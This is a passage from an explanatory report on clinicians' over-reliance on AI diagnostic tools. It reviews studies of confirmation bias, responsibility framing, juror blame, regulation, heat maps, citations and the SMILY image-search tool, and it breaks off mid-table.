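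The second link may run in either direction. The researchers' explanation is that people who feel reassured by a tool follow it more closely. But participants rated their confidence after giving their estimate, so agreeing with the tool may have made them more confident. Average confidence rose from 3.30 when they worked alone to 3.64 with the tool. Some increase was reasonable because accuracy also improved. However, a pathologist who feels more certain after adopting a wrong figure has less reason to check it.

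### When the tool repeats the expert's mistake

A negative consultation requires a correct first answer, so it excludes cases in which the clinician and the tool are both wrong. In these cases the tool may do harm by discouraging the clinician from reconsidering. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Researchers use the term *false confirmation* for cases in which a tool's error appears to support a clinician's error.

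Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this pattern among the same 28 experts. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than five points from the reference standard. In 78 cases, the tool was wrong in the same direction as an expert's wrong first estimate and within 15 points of it. They compared these with 139 cases in which the tool was further from the expert's estimate.

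| | Tool close to the wrong first estimate | Tool far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the tool's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seemed to give the tool more weight when it roughly agreed with them, and they were also more confident. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of recurring ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong assessment after the AI system confirmed it. Such cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors.

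The weights in the pathology study are weaker evidence than the table suggests. When the expert's estimate and the tool's are close, a regression cannot easily separate their effects on the final answer. The researchers also selected cases in which the final estimate was still wrong. In the first group, that estimate had to be wrong in the same direction as the other two, which excluded experts who had corrected themselves. The second group had no such condition and could include cases with accurate advice.

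Giving more weight to advice close to one's own estimate isn't always a bias. A pathologist who knows that a tool sometimes fails badly has good reason to doubt it when its figure is 40 points from their own.

The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, because agreement often deserves some confidence. In the earlier example of 200 patients, the clinician and the tool agreed from the start on 145 and were right about 135 of those, or 93%, whereas the clinician alone was right about only 75% of all patients. But both were wrong about the other 10, when about 6 shared errors would be expected if their errors were independent. The more often a tool fails on the images that people find difficult, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that the clinician is right, and clinicians usually have no figure for how often this happens.

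The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but it appeared to weaken it. When experts' assisted estimates were wrong, the distance between the tool's estimate and their own first estimate was a weaker predictor of whether they stayed close to the tool under time pressure than without it. One possible reason is that hurried experts relied on the tool whether or not it agreed with them.

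### Telling physicians who is responsible

Clinicians might check advice more carefully if they expected to be held responsible for its mistakes. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this idea between December 2025 and January 2026. They recruited licensed hospital physicians through a Chinese online platform and gave them five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination.

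The physicians diagnosed each case, rated their confidence and then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2, a language model. If the two diagnoses differed, physicians could change theirs. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- The *full responsibility* group read a statement that placed responsibility on the physician.
- The *equal responsibility* group read that the physician and the AI developers shared it equally.
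- In the *dynamic responsibility* group, reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the model disagreed.
- The control group had no such rule.

| Group | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

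The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group was 9.6 points less accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, perhaps because physicians in the control group already assumed they were.

Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The trial also cannot show that accountability was what helped the dynamic group, because a reminder that appears during a disagreement also prompts the physician to look at the case again. Separating the two effects would require another group to receive an equally noticeable prompt that said only "check this case again".

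The results are also hard to interpret because the article does not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, yet the equal group finished with the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group with the highest. Changing more answers should have helped both groups if the model was usually right on these examination cases. If it was often wrong, the dynamic group may have been much better at telling good advice from bad. A count of how many changes led to right answers and how many to wrong ones would settle this.

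The article defines the confidence gap as the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported gap of 0.040 probably compares average confidence with average accuracy, which can match closely even if physicians are confident about the wrong cases. If the researchers had calculated the gap for each answer and then averaged, 0.040 would mean that physicians were nearly certain when they were right and had almost no confidence when they were wrong, which is hard to believe of a group that got 28% of its diagnoses wrong.

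After the researchers excluded nine physicians who failed attention checks, each of the four groups had 24. The article describes simple randomisation, which would split 96 people this evenly only about once in 900 tries. The platform may have balanced the groups, though the article doesn't mention this. Liu and Wu specified their outcomes and analyses before collecting data, which gives some protection against selective reporting, but another trial is needed to confirm the size of the benefit.

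The procedure did not help physicians with false confirmation. When the physician and GPT-5.2 agreed, the software went straight to the next case, so a shared mistake became final. Any reminder that appears only when the two disagree would have the same limitation in hospitals. Frequent reminders might also lose their effect, as frequent alarms do.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides AI

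In practice, a court may decide who was responsible. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed something serious. The main study, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025), had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

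In one invented case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers varied what the AI system had found. When it had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided against the radiologist in the bleeding case and 78.7% did so in the cancer case. Jurors were less likely to do so when the system had agreed with the radiologist.

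The radiologist made the same mistake in each version of a case, so the system's output changed how blameworthy the mistake appeared. This is partly reasonable, because a specific warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But the jurors also knew that the warning was right, which the radiologist could not have known at the time.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged the radiologist less severely when they learned the system's error rate. The error rate matters because most flags in screening are false, as in the earlier example, and a juror who hears about only one correct flag may well assume the system is nearly always correct.

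Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The second review had not changed the diagnosis or helped the patient.

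That is useful to a hospital's lawyers, but it doesn't show that a second review catches more errors. A radiologist could satisfy a two-review rule by reopening the scan for a few seconds. Careful second reviews would take time from other patients, and the pathology experiment gives some reason to think that hurried clinicians rely on tools more.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Legal scholars had argued that following non-standard advice would increase physicians' liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that the US experiments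 instead suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. They add that this may not apply in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability.

Mock jurors' decisions also may not predict real verdicts. Mock jurors read a short account of a case, while a real jury hears witnesses from both sides and must decide together. Many malpractice claims end in a settlement, though lawyers' expectations about juries can influence the amount.

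Fear of a lawsuit could still change diagnoses before any case reaches court. Bernstein told Axios that he was concerned about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. A radiologist might recall every woman the algorithm flags for this reason. Researchers would count the unnecessary recalls as over-reliance on the algorithm, even though the radiologist might have recognised many of the flags as wrong. Training the radiologist to spot errors would do little to reduce these recalls.

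No experiment here tests whether the risk of being blamed by jurors changes doctors' decisions. The juror studies measure blame but not doctors' responses to it, and Liu and Wu measured physicians' decisions in a simulation that carried no risk of a lawsuit.

### What the law expects of the reviewer

Doctors' organisations want to remove some of this pressure. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 calling for laws to protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation. The association also wants vendors to be liable for defective products. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) adds that the association would hold hospitals and other organisations responsible for harmful errors when they require a specific product.

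The association's argument is strongest when a physician can't check what the tool has done. A triage system might misjudge how ill a patient is without the physician knowing, or a plausible recommendation might rest on incomplete laboratory results. Makers can currently avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to a doctor. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

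If the equal-responsibility result in Liu and Wu's trial is real, physicians who believe that someone else shares the blame may make worse use of a tool's advice, and broad legal protection could have the same effect. A narrower law could protect a physician who examined the evidence and recorded a reason for overruling the tool, but not one who never examined the evidence.

*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, that British clinicians could also face allegations of negligence for rejecting an algorithm's good advice or following its bad advice. Patients in England and Wales may find it hard to claim against a manufacturer, because courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Negligence law is more flexible, but a claimant has to prove who caused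 the harm, which can be difficult when several companies helped to build a system.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exemption mostly covers tools that work with written records and test results. In 2022 guidance, the FDA also excluded software for time-critical decisions, partly because it considered automation bias more likely when users have little time. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the requirement for independent review comes from the Act itself.

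The pathology experiment offers limited support for the FDA's concern about time. Experts relied on the tool more under the ten-second limit, but did not give up correct judgements more often. Being able to check the tool's advice may not be enough, since some participants followed it to the wrong side of the 25% line even though they could display the cells the tool had counted.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the Act calls automation bias, and disregard or override that output. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in November 2026. When they do, awareness alone may achieve little, given how much wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20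 hours of AI training. Doctors may also choose not to override a tool if they expect a court to punish them for doing so.

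## Checking advice through explanations and citations

The US exemption for decision-support software is based on the assumption that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can review the basis for it. Developers often add explanations to diagnostic tools for the same reason. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the FDA has also called for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable.

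Suppose a tool reports pneumonia on an 85-year-old's chest X-ray because pneumonia was common among the older patients in its training data. The tool also displays a heat map of the areas that supposedly influenced the result most, and the brightest patch lies over thinning bone instead of the lungs. A physician who notices this might discount the tool and diagnose heart failure. For an explanation to prevent an error in this way, four premises have to hold:

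1. The explanation reflects what drove the output.
2. Wrong outputs come with explanations that look wrong.
3. The clinician can see this in the time available.
4. Seeing it changes the decision.

An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping anyone catch an error. If it makes advice more persuasive, clinicians will accept more of it, right or wrong, and do better on average as long as the tool is usually right. To test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, researchers have to include wrong advice and report those cases separately, which many studies don't do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but all the advice in the study was correct. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found only two in which clinical users received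 explanations, and none that tested whether explanations influenced their decisions.

### Where heat maps, rationales and citations come from

A common method for making heat maps is *Grad-CAM*. An image-recognition network turns an X-ray into a stack of small grids, each of which records where a particular visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger, and uses the results as weights:

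heat at one spot = (weight 1 × pattern 1 at that spot) + (weight 2 × pattern 2 at that spot) + …

The software sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the image. The grid is often only seven by seven squares, so one hot square can cover much of a joint.

The first premise can be false for heat maps. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that some maps change substantially after tiny image changes, and that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. The second premise can also be false, because heat maps show which part of an image mattered but not how it affected the diagnosis. For example, a bright patch over a mole is equally consistent with a correct or an incorrect diagnosis of melanoma.

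Text rationales vary in how closely they are tied to the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system in which the two are closely tied. The system checks a skin image for known features of melanoma and diagnoses the cancer if it detects at least two. Its explanation lists the features that determined the diagnosis and outlines them on the image, although nobody can see why the network detected each one.

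With *chain-of-thought* prompting, a language model writes out step-by-step reasoning that leads to a diagnosis. The written steps may shape the answer, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that they can misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

The link between a diagnosis and its explanation is weakest when one program makes the diagnosis and another explains it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an image classifier to diagnose skin conditions and GPT-4V, a language model that also processes images, to write reasons for the classifier's predictions. GPT-4V played no part in the diagnosis, so the reasons it wrote did not come from the process that produced the predictions.

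*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested CORA, a program that answers dermatology questions by searching clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. Software converts the question and the stored passages into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 50 closest passages. A language model checks whether these contain enough information and, if not, rewrites the query and searches again, up to twice. A ranking program then picks the ten best passages, and another language model answers from them and cites the ones it used.

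This procedure does not guarantee that the answer follows from the listed passages. The search also favours passages on the right topic, which may discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. But unlike a heat map, a citation lets a clinician compare the answer with a source, so it matters less whether that source influenced the answer.

### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

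Wrong diagnoses often come with reasons that contain no obvious mistake. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), physicians rated the reasoning of several language models on skin cases. For two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, they often rated factual accuracy near the maximum whether or not the diagnosis was right. Right and wrong answers differed most clearly in how specifically the model described the skin. A dermatologist who checked these rationales for false statements would have caught few of the wrong diagnoses, and might have caught more by looking for vague descriptions.

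Lay people seem to do the opposite. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts in Xu and colleagues' study found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

An accurate description can also support a wrong diagnosis. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the classifier wrongly labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's rationale cited the mole's mismatched halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma and the description was accurate, so a reader without medical training had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

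The CORA study allows a rough count of how often citations gave a wrong answer away. For 192 questions, three physicians each judged whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer, and the majority view counted. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation judged supportive | 143 | 11 |
| No citation judged supportive | 25 | 13 |

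The citations looked inadequate for 13 of the 24 wrong answers, so the second premise held about half the time. They also looked inadequate for 25 of the 168 correct answers. A physician who knew nothing else and rejected every answer without a supportive citation would lose 25 correct answers to avoid 13 wrong ones. Missing support is a better reason for physicians to keep their own answer when they already had good grounds for it.

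### A heat map over the wrong part of the X-ray

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the argument for explanations under unusually favorable conditions. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

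The researchers built some models to be reasonably accurate and others to be biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant areas, such as regions of low bone density.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
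| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians working without a model were right 73.0% of the time, so biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding the heat map raised accuracy with the biased model by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. The heat map made a similarly small difference when the model was sound.

The heat maps did point to evidence unrelated to the disease, so the failure is hard to blame on the first two premises. Clinicians may have overlooked the highlighted bone, not known what the colours meant, or noticed the problem and followed the prediction anyway. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. None of the participants' professions specialises in reading images, and a radiologist might have been more suspicious of a bright patch over bone.

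The clinicians also had little chance to learn what was wrong with a biased model. Each participant saw six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). A clinician may take one odd heat map for a glitch, but would have better reason to suspect the model after seeing the same odd pattern in 30 elderly patients.

### Ten seconds with a heat map

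Heat maps did not help specialists in a pilot study of mammography either. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to read 15 mammograms and give each breast a BI-RADS category, which produced 2,760 decisions. The researchers invented the 30 AI suggestions and made 8 of them wrong. Radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

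The first part of the study compared three groups. One saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heat map, and the third had a heat map and a bar chart of features, such as a lump's shape and margin, that had supposedly influenced the suggestion. The groups' errors did not differ significantly.

In the second part, all the radiologists had access to both explanations, but some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. The videos made no significant difference. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a radiologist identify which of the next 30 suggestions are wrong.

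The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where it was available, but kept it open for 13% of the examination time, or about ten seconds out of an average of 79. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in 9% of cases. Ten seconds may be enough to see which tissue the map marks, but probably not to work out whether that tissue justifies the suggested category.

These heat maps were also a weak test of the argument. A senior radiologist drew them by hand, so they couldn't show how an algorithm had reached its result. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by a single BI-RADS step, and a map can mark the right lump even when the rating of how suspicious it is is wrong. The study also had only 92 radiologists across seven groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

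Adding heat maps to AI predictions did not significantly improve accuracy in an experiment described by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The review rated only 15.7% of its studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

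### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

In a much larger experiment, Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of output: a prediction with only a confidence figure, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, and a text rationale from GPT-4V. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The detailed results here come from the 2025 preprint.

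In the first part, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanoma or harmless. Each saw 12 images, and the classifier got ten of them right. Using it raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the classifier was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
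| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if they simply made people more willing to follow the prediction. The text rationale produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points, but only because ten of the 12 predictions were correct. On these figures, people shown the rationale would be more accurate on average than people shown only the prediction if the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time, but they would still be less accurate on the cases it got wrong.

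In the second part, 153 primary-care physicians named the most likely skin disease from a photograph. This task was much harder, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the classifier. Using the classifier raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four outputs, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the classifier's errors.

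The physicians may have had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Each received about 2.5 wrong predictions, for a total of about 380 across all physicians. If they could solve 11.5% of those cases without help, wrong advice could have changed at most about 44 correct answers, divided among four kinds of output. Their average accuracy on these cases could hardly have fallen far, even if they had followed every wrong prediction.

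A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task supports the conclusion somewhat better. After adjustment, students were about 7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be right only when the classifier was right. But that measure also counts anyone who simply couldn't solve the cases the classifier got wrong.

Zewe reports that physicians did best when shown only the classifier's prediction. It raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for the text rationale. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the study doesn't show that text rationales make physicians less accurate than the prediction alone does. The rationales did appear to help physicians judge their own answers, since the correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a text rationale and 0.08 without the classifier.

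### Citations for wrong answers

The CORA study, from August 2026, is the most detailed test of whether physicians can check advice against its sources. It included 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and the passages it cited. They had to say whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

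Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's output. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA had agreed with the physician's original answer in six of those 23 cases, so wrong advice can explain at most 17 of them.

Judging from the counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer. They still showed some judgement about when to rely on it. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time (RAIR), and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (RSR). These rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought any citation supported CORA's answer.

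| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians who disagreed with CORA switched to its answer in 77% of cases when the answer was right and 65% when it was wrong. So once they had accepted a citation, they could hardly tell good advice from bad. When no citation seemed supportive, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also two-thirds of the correct advice they needed.

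The fourth premise seems to hold for citations, because physicians' decisions closely followed their view of the evidence. They went wrong earlier, when they judged that a passage supported an incorrect answer. The study assumes that no source could truly support such an answer. That is probably right in most cases, but the questions came mainly from collections of medical exam questions, and a current guideline might occasionally contradict an old answer key.

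The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they are based on few decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The gap between the two figures is still large enough to take seriously.

The gap also doesn't prove that citations caused physicians to switch. The researchers recorded whether a physician found a citation supportive but didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. A physician who knows the subject well may see that the passage is irrelevant and that CORA is wrong, while an unsure colleague may accept both. This difference in knowledge could explain much of the gap even if the citations had no influence. A better experiment would randomly assign physicians to see the same wrong answer with a convincing passage, an irrelevant passage or none. The researchers propose a similar design.

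The study also does not show how much of the overall improvement came from citations, because every physician saw them. Some of the gain may have come from CORA's answers alone, or from the chance to reconsider the question.

Checking was probably easier in this study than it would be in a clinic. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, no question had more than five cited passages, and physicians had to rate each passage before continuing. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA had classified its search results as sufficient, 45.5% of the larger collection. They hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, whereas in practice a well-known name might make a weak passage more convincing.

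### Where explanations help

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without a language model. The second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the fourth saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

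| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Share of wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

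Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to their being better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes. In the last column, however, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often only when compared with those who saw the list of five. They followed them about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

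Radiologists also didn't seem less likely to follow advice when its explanation contained errors. When the step-by-step output gave a correct diagnosis, they followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% of cases with a flawed one.

Part of the benefit came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning gave it one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases, which could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points if they followed its advice nine times in ten. The advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. It was not significant in an analysis of only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, but that analysis left out many of the cases where help mattered most.

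Explanations that use a specialist's own concepts have also shown some benefit. In the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The improvement was unrelated to their level of experience. This gain could come from rejecting more wrong predictions or accepting more correct ones. In the earlier melanoma study of 116 clinicians, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, which would be a benefit only if the advice was reliable.

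Explanations therefore seem more likely to reduce under-reliance than to protect clinicians from a tool's errors. The physicians in the CORA study corrected far more of their own mistakes when they found a citation supportive. A heat map might also have helped the bone-age radiologists in the hospital field study by directing them to a particular growth plate to compare with the reference images.

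## Search tools that let pathologists test the algorithm

Heat maps and lists of citations don't show how an algorithm's output would change if its input were different. A pathologist puzzled by a highlighted patch, for example, can't find out what the tool would have produced without it. Some researchers have therefore built tools that let pathologists change the input and see how the output changes. The new output comes from the algorithm itself, so it shows the algorithm's actual behavior, which a written rationale can misrepresent, but the pathologist still has to work out what the change means.

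*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes one such tool, SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which searches past cases for similar tissue images that already have a diagnosis. It doesn't propose a diagnosis itself. Pathologists already search textbooks in a similar way when they are unsure. One pathologist who helped design SMILY wanted a "safety net" against overlooking another disease that looks much the same. The experiments on SMILY and the later tools described here took place outside patient care.

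### How the search works

SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers. The numbers work like map coordinates, but in 128 directions instead of two, and images that look alike get nearby positions. *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (Hegde and Cai, 2019) reports that the network learned to do this from 5 billion ordinary pictures of things like dogs and trees, none of them pathology slides. SMILY computes the positions of its stored tissue images in advance. When a pathologist submits a new image, the *query*, SMILY computes its position and shows the closest stored images, its *nearest neighbours*, about 15 to a page.

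A single distance can't capture everything a pathologist might mean by "similar". Two images may be close because they share a gland shape, some inflammation or a stain that came out too pink. The program can't identify which of these matters for the patient, and the pathologist may care about the inflammation first and then the glands. The designers gave pathologists three ways to move the query without changing the network.

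With *refine by region*, the pathologist crops the image to the part that matters, and the program searches again using only the crop. This works for a single gland but not for a pattern spread across the whole image.

With *refine by example*, the pathologist marks useful search results. The program averages their embeddings and searches for images with embeddings close to that average, ignoring the original image. The average also reflects anything else the chosen images share. One pathologist kept picking examples with a lot of stroma, the supporting tissue between glands, and the results did not improve until he switched to a different method.

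That method was *refine by concept*, which provides a slider for a named feature, such as fused glands. To build the sliders, two pathologists recorded which features were present in 100 images. For each feature, the researchers then trained a linear classifier, a formula that gives every embedding a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₈x₁₂₈ + constant

The x values are the 128 numbers in an image's embedding. Training adjusts the weights, w, until images with fused glands tend to score above zero and the others below it. The images that score exactly zero would lie on a flat boundary between the two groups. Read as an arrow, the weights point straight across this boundary towards the images with fused glands, and that arrow is the concept's direction, V. Moving the slider by an amount a shifts the query q to a new position:

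q′ = q + a·V

The program then shows the nearest neighbours of q′. A negative a moves the query away from the concept.

Twenty labelled images were enough to learn a direction close to the one learned from the full set, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the directions are identical). A hospital could therefore add a slider with little labelling and without retraining the network.

Pathologists who moved the slider away from fused glands expected to see separate glands, but sometimes saw tissue with no glands at all, because the classifier had learned to distinguish fused glands from everything else. The researchers fixed this by training some directions on examples of both a feature and its opposite.

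### A borderline prostate cancer

Pathologists assign prostate cancer a Gleason grade, which indicates how severe the cancer is likely to be and can determine whether the patient has surgery or is only monitored. A key difference between grades 3 and 4 is how far the glands have fused. Fusion is gradual, so some tissue falls between the two grades.

A made-up example with two coordinates instead of 128 shows what the slider does in such a case. Suppose the patient's image is at (2, 3) and the direction for fused glands is (0.8, 0.6). The closest stored image, at (1.8, 2.9), is a grade 3 cancer 0.22 units away. A grade 4 cancer at (3.0, 3.8) is 1.28 units away and doesn't appear on the first page of results. If the pathologist moves the slider by 1, the query shifts to (2.8, 3.6). The grade 4 cancer is then 0.28 units away and the grade 3 cancer 1.22, so their order in the results reverses.

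On a full page of 15 results, the change might look like this:

| Slider setting | Grade 3 images | Grade 4 images |
|---|---|---|
| Towards separate glands | 13 | 2 |
| Not moved | 8 | 7 |
| Towards fused glands | 3 | 12 |

The pathologist can now compare the patient's glands with glands from past cases, ranging from clearly separate to clearly fused, and see which grade other pathologists gave to similar-looking tissue. Study participants found the slider particularly useful for such cases.

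At its maximum setting, the slider also sometimes returned harmless stroma containing small dots that resemble heavily fused glands. A pathologist would recognise this mistake immediately, but others are less obvious. When the researchers showed another pathologist the images without naming the concept, the pathologist named fused glands and three other features. Two of those tend to occur with fused glands, so the slider had probably learned a mixture of features.

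### Better searches, similar diagnoses

Cai and colleagues first tested whether the three methods changed the results as intended. Pathologists rated how strongly the desired feature was present on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Method | Query images | Average rating, before → after | Feature more present after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 10 | 2.8 → 5.3 | 88% |
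| Example | 40 | 2.8 → 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | 40 | 2.6 → 5.4 | 99% |

Refining by example made the feature less present in 7% of comparisons, usually because the first results contained no good examples or the chosen examples also showed other features. All three methods mostly worked as intended, but search results that show more fused glands don't necessarily lead to a better diagnosis.

The second study therefore had 12 pathologists diagnose six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. Each participant used SMILY for three images and, for the other three, a conventional version that showed only a ranked list of similar images.

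| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Conventional version | SMILY |
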